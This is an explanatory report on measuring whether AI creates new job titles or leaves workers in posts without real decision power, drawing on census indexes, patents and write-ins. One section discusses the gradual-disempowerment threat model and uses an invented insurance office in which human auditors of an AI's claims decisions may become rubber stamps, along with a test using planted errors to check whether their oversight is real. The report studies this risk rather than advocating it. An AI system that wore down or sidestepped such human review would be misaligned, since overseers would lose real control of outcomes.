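# Measuring whether AI creates new human roles or displaces human agency

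## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can take over work that people do for a living, and it can create work that nobody did before. Labour economists have studied both effects for earlier technologies. They date new work by comparing successive editions of an official list of job titles to see which titles have appeared. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that by 2018 most American workers were in specialties that were not on the US list in 1940.

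Research on the risks of advanced AI raises a possibility that a list of job titles may miss. People could keep their jobs and salaries while machines take over the decisions they used to make. In any field it enters, then, AI could create work for people, take work away, or leave people in their jobs without real decisions to make. More than one of these can happen in the same firm. Measuring these effects is of little use unless the results come while someone can still act on them, which is hard when statistics can take years to compile.

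### Tasks, titles and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as checking an invoice. "Every job is a bundle of tasks," as Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement*: a radiologist reads X-rays, but also talks to patients, consults other physicians and manages staff. Official statisticians use nearly the same idea. In the ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007), a job is the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, and an occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar. (The ILO, or International Labour Organization, is the United Nations agency for work.)

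A job title is narrower than an occupation. "Wind turbine erector" is a job title in the index that US Census Bureau staff use to classify people's descriptions of their work. Published figures group the index's roughly 30,000 occupational titles into several hundred occupations, so much can change within an occupation without changing its published total. Employers can also change a job's title without changing the work. The US occupational classification is based on duties instead. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, two workers with the same title can belong to different occupations if they do different things.

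New work is work under job titles that an official index did not contain at an earlier date. A title's vintage is the period in which it first entered the index. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) dates "artificial intelligence specialist" to the 2000 edition of the census index. The paper contrasts new work with more work, which is a larger quantity of what people already do. The boundary between them is blurry. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and "Amazon warehouse picker" was arguably a new occupation. But *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) classes this work as closer to more work, because the skills were already common or quick to learn.

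Automation is technology that does a worker's tasks, while augmentation is technology that extends the worker's output or makes it more valuable. In their study of patents, Autor and colleagues classify a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine as automation and link it to the tasks of mail handlers. They classify a 1999 patent for a way of strengthening fingernails as augmentation and link it to the occupation that includes nail technicians, since it gives them one more service to sell. Occupations with a lot of automation also tend to have a lot of augmentation. Papers use the terms differently. Acemoglu and colleagues use "labor-augmenting" only for tools that speed up existing tasks, such as an electric cable stripper, and use "new task-creating" for technologies such as fibre-optic cabling, which gave electricians new things to know.

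### The task model

The usual model covering both automation and new work comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in papers from 2018 and 2019. In its simplest form, all the tasks in the economy lie along a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that suit machines best at the low end and the newest and most complex tasks at the high end. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest. Because the line always has length 1, the human share of tasks is N − I.

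Automation raises I as machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do, which economists call displacement. Between 1920 and 1940, for instance, AT&T brought mechanical switching to the American telephone network city by city. Autor and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade of the change. N rises when new tasks appear that employers pay people to do, which is called reinstatement. Because the line has a fixed length, each new task at the top pushes an old one off the bottom.

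Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4, so that people do 0.6 of all tasks.

| | N | I | Machines do | People do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.0 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Automation, no new tasks | 10.0 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Automation, and new tasks at the same pace | 10.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Automation faster than new tasks | 10.2 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When N and I both rise by 0.2, people lose every task between 9.4 and 9.6 and gain the ones between 10.0 and 10.2. A third of their work is new, but the human share is unchanged, so looking only at the share would miss this. The people who do the new tasks need not be the ones who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers who lost their jobs to automation rarely became computer programmers.

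With no new tasks, the human share could only shrink, and people would crowd into an ever narrower range of activities. Autor and colleagues argue that history rules this out, because labour's share of national income has risen as well as fallen and the variety of paid work has widened. If buyers spread their spending evenly over tasks, N − I is also labour's share of income. That share has fallen by about 6 percentage points in the United States since the early 2000s, which in the model would mean that I has risen by 0.06 more than N. This stretches a very simple model, since other things move the labour share too.

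The model does not represent who makes decisions, so a task done by a person adds the same amount to N − I even if the person only clicks "approve".

### Holding a role and making decisions

Human agency is people's effective power to make decisions, contest them and reverse them. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from the American research institute RAND, describes it more simply as the ability to make decisions and shape the future. A person can hold a post or give formal approval without having this power. Shareholders, for example, have formal power over a company's board but often have little control over what it does. Economists who study organisations call the right to decide "formal authority" and actual control of what happens "real authority".

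Acemoglu and colleagues use a hypothetical case about aircraft mechanics to show how an AI tool can affect roles and agency separately. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. In the example, the Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through cameras on the technician's hard hat and directs the work. The technician needs no certificate, just basic tools and a willingness to follow instructions, and is "little more than eyes and hands" for the system. A second tool, the AMT Assistant, recommends tests and repairs to a trained technician, who can then take on harder diagnoses. An airline could employ the same number of people under the same title with either tool. Pay would probably differ, since Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to fall with the Automator even if airlines hire more technicians.

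Something like this has already happened with older software. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that computers changed over roughly forty years. For accounting clerks, software took over the filing and basic arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations. Their numbers fell by 32 percent and their wages rose by 39 percent. For inventory clerks, software and handheld scanners took over the skilled work of tracking stock and calculating prices, leaving mainly counting and stocking. Their numbers rose by 175 percent and their wages fell by 13 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because skill is not the same as the power to decide, but it does show that an occupation can add jobs while each job comes to require less thinking.

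Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for it and describes the end state as one in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly after a long period of apparent prosperity.

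### An invented insurance office

Consider an invented example, with invented numbers, in which a hundred claims handlers at an insurance company decide 100,000 claims a year, about a thousand each. The company then adopts an AI system that issues a decision to pay or refuse each claim. Thirty of the handlers become "AI claims auditors". Each auditor reviews a thousand doubtful or disputed claims a year and has the right to overturn the system's decisions. The other seventy keep the title of claims handler, but they now collect documents and talk to claimants instead of deciding claims.

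From there the story can go several ways, depending on how often the auditors overturn the system and how many posts the company keeps.

| Outcome | Posts | Claims that auditors review | Decisions that auditors overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles kept, decisions kept | 70 handlers, 30 auditors | 30,000 | 3,600 (12%) |
| Roles kept, decisions lost | 70 handlers, 30 auditors | 30,000 | 30 (0.1%) |
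| Roles lost, decisions kept | 10 auditors | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) |
| Roles lost, decisions lost | None | 0 | 0 |

"Kept" is relative, because people decided every claim before the AI arrived. Even where the auditors overturn 3,600 decisions, the system's answer stands in the other 96,400. Still, a claimant with a doubtful case faces a person who can change the result and regularly does. This is nearly as true in the office with ten auditors, where ninety people have lost their posts, because the company sends those ten only the hardest claims and they overturn three in ten of them.

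Counting job titles separates an office with ten auditors, an office with nobody in it, and an office with a hundred staff. But it can't separate the two offices with a hundred staff, because both have seventy handlers and thirty auditors, even though each auditor changes 120 decisions a year in one office and one in the other. If enough people around the country wrote "AI claims auditor" on their census forms, the Census Bureau would add the title to its index, and each office would then add thirty people to the count of new work. In the task model, both offices raise N, since nobody reviewed an AI's claims decisions before. Figures by occupation could show even less. If handlers and auditors fall under the same code, the total for each office is a hundred people both before and after.

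Pay might reveal the difference. If auditing amounts to clicking "approve", the company has little reason to pay a handler's salary for it. But a regulator that requires a human signature could keep the auditors' pay high however little they do.

The overturn rate can also be ambiguous. A rate of 0.1 percent could result from auditors having four minutes per claim and a manager who dislikes reversals, or from attentive auditors checking a system that is nearly always right. To find out which, the company could add 200 deliberately wrong decisions to the queue. If the auditors catch 180 of them, they still have real power over the outcome, even if they seldom need to use it, but if they catch only six, they do not. A high rate can overstate the auditors' power if most reversals only correct misspelt names.

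### What counts as early

A warning is early if it comes before the change is hard to reverse. How many months that allows depends on the field. Six months after the AI system arrives, the insurance company could switch it off and recover fairly quickly, because everyone there was deciding claims half a year ago. After ten years, many of those people have retired and nobody who joined since has ever decided a claim, so the company would have to train handlers with hardly anyone left to teach them. A collapse in the overturn rate is therefore a much more useful warning in month six than in year ten.

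Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations check this by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. This depends on whether they have kept the expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures for deliberating. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track who takes part in decisions over time, because no single change looks catastrophic. Kulveit and colleagues think that, for society as a whole, the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

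Automation can start to become harder to reverse before any job disappears. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once a task looks like a candidate for automation, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in people's ability to do it. A student who hears that insurers are buying claims software may never train as a claims handler. If that is right, an indicator based on job losses may detect the change late. New job titles take even longer to appear in the Census Bureau's index, because the Bureau adds a title only after enough people hold it.

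## New job titles in the US census index, 1940–2018

Census Bureau staff use the Alphabetical Index of Occupations and Industries to classify people's descriptions of their work. The Bureau has classified occupations this way since 1900 and publishes a new edition of the index for each census. It compiles the index for its own coders, but Lin (2009) noticed in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* that such official lists also record, by accident, how work has changed.

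### How a title gets into the index

When coders repeatedly find a description that fits no existing title, they report it to their managers, who decide whether the work is distinct and common enough to deserve an entry. Autor and colleagues give "sommelier" as an example. Restaurants had sommeliers long before the title entered the index in 2010, but there were too few of them, so the census counted them as restaurant servers. "Mental-health counselor" entered in 1970 after a similar wait.

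A title enters the index roughly when the job becomes common, which can be long after someone first did it. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census. "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition.

Autor and colleagues checked the index against ordinary language by tracking how often each title appeared in Google's digitised books. The median new title entered the index in roughly the decade when its use in print peaked, or the decade before. The index therefore follows real usage, which is reassuring for historical work, but it is less useful as an early warning because a job is usually near the height of its prominence by the time the Bureau lists it.

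Technology explains only some of the additions. These are a few that Autor and colleagues pick out:

| Edition | Linked to a technology | Linked to tastes, incomes or population |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Airplane designer | Tattooer |
| 1970 | Engineer, computer application | Mental-health counselor |
| 1990 | Circuit layout designer | Conference planner |
| 2010 | Technician, wind turbine | Sommelier |
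| 2018 | Cybersecurity analyst | Drama therapist |

Old professions also split into specialties. Dentistry gained "pediatric orthodontist" when dentists took on a new group of patients, and "maxillofacial surgeon" when they began to offer a new kind of treatment.

### From lists of titles to numbers of workers

Lin wanted to know which American cities adapt fastest to new technology, so he estimated how many people in each city did new work. His method, which has become the standard one, starts by comparing two editions of an official list. Lin made three such comparisons, using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a former US Department of Labor catalogue, for 1965–1977 and 1977–1991, and the census index for 1990–2000.

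The next step, removing titles that only look new, takes the most work. Agencies often rename jobs and change their code numbers. For the first two comparisons, the Department of Labor had published conversion tables that separate real additions from changes of name or code. Lin used the 1991 table to discard 310 apparently new titles that were actually old ones. For 2000, he matched the text of the two editions by computer, allowing for differences in typography, and then checked the unmatched titles by hand. He has since put the resulting lists online for other researchers.

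That leaves a list of new titles but no workers. Public census data give each person's occupation, such as "computer programmers", without the narrower title inside it. Lin got round this with a ratio, which he calls ν (the Greek letter nu). For each occupation,

ν = number of new titles ÷ number of all titles,

and the estimated number of people in new work is ν multiplied by the number of people in the occupation. Adding up these estimates and dividing by total employment gives the share of all workers in new work.

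In the 2000 index, for example, the occupation "network systems and data communication analysts" had 30 titles, including "web designer" and "network engineer". Twenty-nine of them were not in the 1990 edition, so ν was 29 ÷ 30, or 0.967. If the occupation had 300,000 workers (an invented figure), the formula would count 290,000 of them as doing new work. "Network and computer systems administrators" also had 30 titles, of which 25 were new, so the same number of workers would give 250,000 workers in new work.

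These are Lin's results for the whole country:

| Lists compared | New titles | All titles | New titles as a share | Workers in new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 1965 and 1977 | 1,152 | 12,695 | 9.1% | 8.5% in 1980 |
| Dictionary, 1977 and 1991 | 830 | 12,741 | 6.5% | 8.2% in 1990 |
| Census index, 1990 and 2000 | 840 | 30,900 | 2.7% | 4.4% in 2000 |

Lin warns against comparing the years directly, so the last column may not show a slowdown. The intervals are 12, 14 and 10 years long, and the 2000 figure comes from a different list with more than twice as many titles.

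The 1990 figure also depends heavily on which titles count as new. The Department of Labor added titles to its 1991 edition in several rounds, and its documentation suggests that the 89 from the last round were the most likely to describe work that had actually appeared in the 1980s. When Lin counted only these instead of all 830, the share of workers in new work in 1990 fell from 8.2 percent to 1.9 percent. For 2000, he built a second list from internal Census Bureau documents, which made little difference. It had 814 titles and gave a share of 4.9 percent, compared with 840 titles and 4.4 percent for the first list.

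Lin's comparisons between groups of workers and between cities are more useful than his totals. In 1980, workers with only a high school diploma were slightly more likely than college graduates to be in new work (9.0 percent against 8.1). By 2000, 8.0 percent of college graduates were in new work, against 2.4 percent of workers with only a high school diploma. Washington, the San Francisco Bay area, Raleigh-Durham and Austin had the highest shares of new work that year. New work also clustered in cities that started with many college graduates and a wide mix of industries, and this held with either version of the lists.

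### Are workers spread evenly over titles?

The formula assumes that each title in an occupation has about the same number of workers. For the network analysts, the estimate changes little if this is wrong. If the one old title had 30,000 workers instead of its even share of 10,000, the number in new work would drop from 290,000 to 270,000. But in an occupation with one new title out of 30, that title might have no workers or half the workforce, and the formula would give the same estimate. Lin points out that most occupations have no new titles and a handful have a great many, so the estimates should be fairly good for both groups. They are less reliable for occupations in between, such as computer programmers in 2000, which had a ν of 0.591.

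Lin tested this with an unusual version of the April 1971 Current Population Survey, the government's regular survey of households. Coders had assigned most workers in it to individual titles in the *Dictionary* as well as to occupations, so he could count the people in new titles. Across occupations, the share of titles that were new accounted for 64 percent of the variation in the share of workers who held them, or 87 percent when he left out titles that nobody in the survey held. New titles also had more workers on average than old titles in the same occupation, which would mean the formula undercounts new work.

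This is decent support, but for one list only. However, the survey took place six years before the 1977 *Dictionary* came out. Only 3,885 of the 12,695 titles appeared in the survey, and most of the new ones had few workers or none. If new titles still had more workers on average, a few of them must have had many. Lin thinks the formula could mislead most in this situation, because a city with many workers in the wrong occupation would appear to have a lot of new work.

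Oddly, agriculture, construction and mining had the highest share of new work of any sector in the 1980 figures, at 13.3 percent. Lin traces this to agricultural engineers, an occupation in which three-quarters of the titles were new. His conclusions about cities held when he reran the analysis without 1980.

### Eight decades of new titles

Autor and colleagues applied the same idea to census indexes from 1930 to 2018. The Bureau does not mark its additions, so they compared each edition with the previous one using software that allows for small differences in wording, then removed false positives by hand. They kept a title only if it added a specialty, a method or tool, or an educational or professional requirement. They excluded "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already listed.

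"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the census index since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production jobs. A new title can describe work that is not entirely new, so these figures do not show that most people do something nobody did in 1940. A solar photovoltaic electrician applies new knowledge to an old trade, and a fingernail technician does work that existed long before there was enough demand for a separate occupation.

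The share of workers in new titles is also uncertain. In a 2019 outline of the project, Autor and colleagues put 13.1 percent of workers in 2015 in titles that had emerged since 1970. Part of the gap between this figure and the later study's probably comes from their sources, because the outline relied on the *Dictionary* for its earlier decades and the later study used the census index throughout. If both figures were exact and nothing else had changed, titles from 1940 to 1970 would account for nearly half of all employment today.

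The outline also sorted new titles into three rough groups:

- "Frontier work" is making, installing and maintaining new technology, as wind turbine technicians do. It made up 39 percent of new work, and its workers earned over 30 percent more than average.
- "Wealth work" is personal service for well-off customers, such as dog grooming or personal training. It made up 52 percent of new work and paid about the average wage.
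- "Last-mile work" is whatever remains for people in a task that machines have almost taken over, such as data entry or packing orders. It made up 9 percent of new work and paid 20 percent less than average.

Last-mile work is a small group, but it affects what a count of titles can show about AI. One example is "chat room host/monitor", from the 2000 index, which is also one of the 29 new titles among the network analysts. Lin's formula therefore counts a person who watches a chat room the same as a person who designs a network. The invented insurance company's "AI claims auditors" would count in the same way, even if they only clicked "approve".

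New work has appeared in different occupations since 1980. Before then, new titles were spread across occupations much as existing jobs were. Typists, secretaries, bookkeepers, foremen and mechanics were in occupations that gained both workers and titles quickly. After 1980, far fewer new titles appeared in the middle of the pay scale, in clerical, production, construction and transport work. Among college graduates, new professional jobs fully offset this decline. Among people without degrees, most of the offset came from low-paid personal and health services. Economists had already documented the decline of middle-paid employment in these decades. Autor and colleagues add that new specialties shifted in the same way, so middle-paid occupations were losing existing jobs while gaining fewer new kinds of work to replace them.

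### Matching patents to occupations

To find out which technologies lead to new titles, Autor and colleagues compared the text of every US utility patent (the standard patent for inventions) issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The first lists the tasks workers perform, taken from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. The second lists the occupation's titles in the census index, which they treat as a description of what the occupation produces. A patent that resembles the tasks counts as automation, and one that resembles the titles counts as augmentation.

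For instance, the text of a 1979 US patent for a wash-and-wear coat resembles the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, so the procedure labels it as automation for them. The same patent can count as both automation and augmentation, depending on the occupation. One for storing confidential information counts as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for billing clerks.

The comparison works on meaning as well as on shared words. Software gives each word a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with related meanings lie close together. "Research" and "quantify" are near neighbours, for example. A document's vector is the average of the vectors of its nouns and verbs, with extra weight on words that are frequent in that document and rare in others. If *p* is the vector of a patent and *d* the vector of an occupation's description, their similarity is

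cos θ = (*p* · *d*) ÷ (|*p*| × |*d*|),

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction. In each decade Autor and colleagues kept the 15 percent of pairs with the highest similarity and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. The logarithm of an occupation's weighted total is its exposure to augmentation or to automation.

The correlation between exposure to automation and exposure to augmentation across occupations was 0.63 in 1940–1980 and 0.74 in 1980–2018. The analysis therefore depends on occupations where the two differ. For example, elevator operators and telegraph operators were much more exposed to automation than to augmentation before 1980, while the reverse was true of industrial engineers after 1980.

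Augmentation patents and automation patents each predict new job titles when tested separately. When Autor and colleagues put both into the same regression, only augmentation predicted them. An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation exposure gained about 2 percent more new titles over a decade. The estimate for automation was close to zero, because automation had predicted new titles only through its correlation with augmentation.

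The method could be circular, because the titles used to identify augmentation patents come from the same index as the new titles those patents are supposed to explain. Once "solar photovoltaic electrician" is in the index, for example, the matching will link solar patents to its occupation. To address this, Autor and colleagues repeated the matching without the new titles, and again with only the first index of each four-decade period. The results were similar both times.

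### Earlier breakthroughs as a test of cause

Titles and patents could still grow together even if neither caused the other. If demand for an occupation's services rises for reasons unrelated to invention, employers hire more specialists and inventors have more reason to patent in the field.

Autor and colleagues tried to rule this out with breakthrough patents. They ranked patents by how little their text resembled patents from the previous five years and how much it resembled those from the next ten, and counted the top tenth in each decade as breakthroughs. A technology with many breakthroughs tends to have more patents of all kinds twenty years later, but a surge of ordinary patents does not predict breakthroughs a decade later. A breakthrough in 1960 can therefore lead to more patents around 1980, and a rise in demand in 1980 cannot have caused that breakthrough.

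Autor and colleagues then used the old breakthroughs as an instrumental variable. They kept only the part of each occupation's later exposure that the breakthroughs predict, and controlled for how many patents of any kind the occupation had been exposed to at the time. This approach would fail if breakthroughs happened to occur in fields where demand was going to grow for decades anyway. As a partial check, they replaced the breakthroughs with the least innovative tenth of patents and found no clear relationship with new titles.

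With this method, 10 percent more augmentation exposure led to between 2 and 3 percent more new titles over a decade, much as before. Automation exposure had no consistent effect on new titles. Ten percent more augmentation exposure raised employment in an occupation by 0.36 percent over a decade, while 10 percent more automation exposure cut it by 0.42 percent. Exposure to patents varies widely between occupations, so the effects can be larger. Doubling augmentation exposure would raise employment by about 2.5 percent over a decade, and doubling automation exposure would cut it by about 2.9 percent.

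Total pay rose slightly more than employment in occupations exposed to augmentation, by 0.44 percent after Autor and colleagues adjusted for changes in who worked in them. This fits the idea that new work needs scarce skills.

All these estimates compare occupations with one another, mostly within the same industry. They show which occupations grow at the expense of others, but not whether a technology raises or lowers the total number of jobs in the country. Subtracting 0.36 from 0.42 would not show that either.

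New job titles depend on demand as well as invention. When imports from China cut demand for American manufactured goods after 1990, the affected occupations gained fewer new titles, though they had shown no such weakness in the 1970s and 1980s. An ageing or growing population has the opposite effect. Autor and colleagues used changes in the age structure to predict which goods and services demand would grow for, and found that occupations with 10 percent more exposure to this demand gained new titles about 1.8 percent faster. This helps explain new titles among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, occupations to which few patents apply. A slowdown in new titles during the spread of AI could therefore come from a recession or a trade war, and an increase could come from an ageing population.

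### Is automation pulling ahead?

Autor and colleagues also estimated the effects for each half of their period. The table gives the change in an occupation's employment over a decade for 10 percent more exposure, first from an ordinary regression and then using the earlier breakthroughs.

| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, ordinary regression | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Augmentation, using breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
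| Automation, ordinary regression | −0.03% | −0.20% |
| Automation, using breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

Every row shows a worse result for workers in the later period. The negative effect of automation has grown, and the positive effect of augmentation has, if anything, shrunk. The association between augmentation and new titles also weakened. Before 1980, 10 percent more augmentation exposure was associated with 2.6 percent more new titles per decade, compared with 1.4 percent more afterwards.

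If the two periods are treated as independent samples, the changes between them in the ordinary regression are about two standard errors for automation and three for augmentation, which would be hard to explain by chance. The estimates that use breakthroughs are better evidence on cause but weaker evidence on acceleration, because neither change is as large as one standard error. These estimates are very imprecise for 1940–1980 because breakthroughs are weak predictors of later patents in that period.

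The periods are also hard to compare because the task descriptions come from the 1939 *Dictionary* for one and the 1977 edition for the other, so a 10 percent difference in exposure may not mean quite the same thing in both. Autor and colleagues call their measures too novel for firm conclusions about acceleration, but write in a plain-language summary that the pattern "tentatively suggests automation may be pulling ahead". That seems about right. Because the data end in 2018, the finding is about robots, software and earlier machines.

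### Faults in the record

The Census Bureau revises the index more thoroughly in some editions than in others. Autor and colleagues found that it left the index largely unchanged between 2000 and 2010 and then updated it substantially for 2018, so they had to treat 2000–2018 as a single interval. "Cybersecurity analyst" is new in the 2018 edition, but the job could have become common at almost any point in those eighteen years. A plot of the raw counts by decade would show new work falling sharply in the 2000s and rising sharply in the 2010s, but much of both changes would be due to when the Bureau revised the index.

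Comparisons between occupations can still be accurate when the Census Bureau misses many new titles. If 60 new titles appeared in computing and 20 in nursing, and the Bureau recorded half of each, the counts would be 30 and 10, and computing would still have three times as many. Autor and colleagues write the observed count as Y = φY\*, where Y\* is the true number and φ is the fraction that the Bureau records. Taking logarithms turns φ into an additive constant, which drops out when they compare occupations in the same decade. This works only if φ is the same for every occupation, so the comparison would be wrong if the Bureau reviewed computing carefully and skipped nursing.

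Irregular updates to the index make it somewhat harder to study past changes in work and much harder to detect new ones early. A kind of work that AI created in 2023 might not appear for years, until an edition is thorough enough to include it, and the next revision of the US occupational classification is not due until 2028.

Reorganisations cause a different sort of error. By 1970 the Bureau had split "lawyers and judges" into two occupations because employment had grown, and in 2000 it moved large numbers of titles between occupations when it introduced "job families". Neither change created any new work. Lin therefore counts titles, which stay attached to much the same jobs, instead of whole occupations. A reorganisation can still distort ν. For example, if an invented occupation has 50,000 workers and 50 titles, five of them new, the formula gives 0.1 × 50,000, or 5,000 people in new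 work. If the Bureau then moves 25 of the old titles to other occupations, along with 10,000 workers, the formula gives 0.2 × 40,000, or 8,000, although nobody's job has changed. The error arises because the formula assumes that workers are spread evenly across titles. If exactly half the workers had moved with half the titles, the result would still be 5,000.

The index also contains little information about work that disappears, because the Bureau seldom deletes a title in case someone writes it on a form again. If an occupation gains ten titles while thirty others fall out of use, a comparison of editions shows a gain of ten. The finding that automation patents have no effect on new titles therefore leaves open the possibility that automation is eliminating hundreds of existing specialties, which is why the separate results on employment are so important.

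Obsolete titles also distort ν. If an occupation has 100 titles, 60 of them new, and 20 of the old ones are obsolete, the formula puts 60 percent of its workers in new work. An even spread of workers across the 80 titles still in use would put 75 percent there. If the obsolete titles are the newer ones, as may happen with jobs tied to a short-lived technology, the formula overstates the share.

Finally, there is a second test of the even spread, and it does not agree with Lin's. The individual records of the 1940 census are now public, including what people wrote about their jobs, so Autor and colleagues could see who actually held new titles. Occupations with a higher share of new titles did have more workers in them, but the number rose less than one for one. Where ν was high, in other words, the formula tended to exaggerate, whereas Lin's 1971 survey had suggested that it undercounts.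 The relationship was tighter when they ranked occupations than when they used the shares themselves. That is a good reason to trust the method on where new work appears more than on how much of it there is, and to count workers' write-ins directly where possible, as Autor and colleagues do in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*

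## What workers wrote on census forms about their own jobs

Lin's formula relies on a guess about how many people hold each job title. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor and colleagues used the write-ins, the answers in people's own words that the Census Bureau uses to assign occupation codes. They drew on the full censuses of 1940 and 1950 and on confidential records from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey, for 18.4 million workers in 2011 and 2014–2023. With these records, they could count the people in new work directly and see what those people earned.

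### From a written answer to a job title

From 1980 to 2018, the form asked what kind of work the person was doing and what their most important duties were, according to Beckhusen's *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems* (2020). It does not ask for a job title. The Bureau tried a separate question about job titles in 1970 but dropped it because the answers were less useful than expected. "Write-in" is a loose term for answers in the older censuses. IPUMS's *1950 Census*, a copy of that year's instructions to census takers, tells them to fill in the form themselves and to ask relatives about anyone who was away.

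Autor and colleagues compared each answer with every index title in the same occupation and gave the worker the title with the highest similarity score. For 1940 and 1950, they compared meanings using vectors, much as they had done with patents. They had to analyse the recent records inside a secure government facility where they could not use the vector software, so they compared spelling instead, cutting each phrase into three-character pieces.

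Suppose a worker wrote "wind turbine tech" and the index has "technician, wind turbine". The words in the answer contain nine three-letter pieces (win, ind, tur and so on) and those in the title contain 15, including all nine from the answer. If every piece counts equally, the similarity is

9 ÷ √(9 × 15) = 0.77.

The real calculation gives more weight to rare pieces. Autor and colleagues accepted a match to a new title only if it scored at least 0.5 in the recent data or 0.7 in the historical data. Otherwise they counted the worker as doing existing work. They set no minimum for old titles, because most people do existing work and false matches to new titles would do more damage.

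Autor and colleagues treated leftover titles as old. When the Census Bureau split "ironworker" into specialties in 2000, it added an entry for ironworkers who did not name a specialty. Counting that entry as new would have put everyone who simply wrote "ironworker" in new work.

If anything, these choices should make the count too low. Matching by spelling also lowers it when people use other words for a new job. For example, "wine steward" and "sommelier" share no three-letter sequence.

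### Fewer people than titles

In 2011–2023, 18.3 percent of workers held titles that had entered the index since 1970. Lin's method gives 32.8 percent for the same titles. The gap varies a lot between groups of occupations:

| Occupation group | New titles as a share of all titles | Workers who held a new title |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
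| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers | 32.8% | 18.3% |

In sales, the Bureau has added many titles that hardly anyone uses. Part of the gap could also arise because the direct count misses people in new specialties who describe themselves in general terms, such as "salesman". Autor and colleagues add that Lin's method assumes a new title reaches its full share of workers at once, when people actually move into new jobs gradually.

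The recent data confirm that the older method is better at locating new work than at measuring how much there is. Across occupation groups, the two methods correlate at 0.91 on each group's share of all new work, but at only 0.51 on the share of each group's workers who are in new work. The 0.91 is somewhat inflated because large groups tend to have a large share of new work under either method.

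This makes the claim in MIT News' *Most work is new work, long-term study of U.S. census data shows* much less secure than it looked in 2024. The claim rests on an estimate that 60 percent of workers have job titles added since 1940. If the older method overstated that figure by as much as it overstates new work since 1970, the true share would be about a third. That correction may be too large, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to attract workers. Nobody has yet checked it directly, because the occupation codes changed so much between 1970 and 1980 that Autor and colleagues could not match recent answers to earlier titles.

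In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers held job titles that had appeared since 1930. That is about the same rate per decade as in the recent data, but Autor and colleagues warn against concluding much from the similarity because people do not move into new titles at a steady pace.

### Who gets new work

People with more education are more likely to be in new work, even compared with others in the same occupation, industry and county. In 2011–2023, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than otherwise similar workers with only a high school diploma, and workers with bachelor's degrees were 1.6 points more likely. Women were 1.1 points more likely than men to be in new work, and self-employed people were 3 points less likely than employees. White workers were slightly more likely than Black, Asian or Hispanic workers to be in new work.

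The evidence on age is weaker than the publicity suggests. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026) describes college graduates under 30 as the main beneficiaries. After adjusting for occupation, industry and county, people under 30 were only about 0.4 points more likely to hold new titles than people aged 30 to 54. Without that adjustment, the older group was 1.3 points more likely to hold them. In 1950, the two groups barely differed once all the controls were in place.

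New work also tends to go to people who have had it before. Autor and colleagues linked the records of 1.8 million people across the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Of the people doing new work in 1940, 19 percent were also doing it in 1950, compared with 7.2 percent of everyone else. Some had kept the same job, but the group was also more likely than similar workers to have moved into titles that entered the index during the 1940s. If AI creates new work in the same way, much of it may go to people who are already good at getting such jobs, and less to people whose old jobs have disappeared.

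### What new work pays

If an employer only renames a job, it has no reason to pay more for it. But if the work needs knowledge that few people have yet, employers should have to pay more for it than they pay similar people in older jobs. Autor and colleagues use this extra pay, the wage premium, as evidence that new work requires scarce human expertise.

They estimated it with the equation

ln *w* = α + β × *New* + controls + error,

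where *w* is a worker's annual earnings, α is a constant for each year, and *New* is 1 for someone in new work and 0 for everyone else. The premium is β. Multiplied by 100, it is in log points, which are close to percentages when small. (At the top of the table they diverge, and 45.1 log points is a difference of 57 percent.) The estimates for 2011–2023 are:

| Workers compared | All new titles | Linked to technology | Other new titles |
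|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15.6 | 45.1 | 1.3 |
| Same occupation | 2.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Also similar education, age, sex and so on | 2.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Also same industry and county | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

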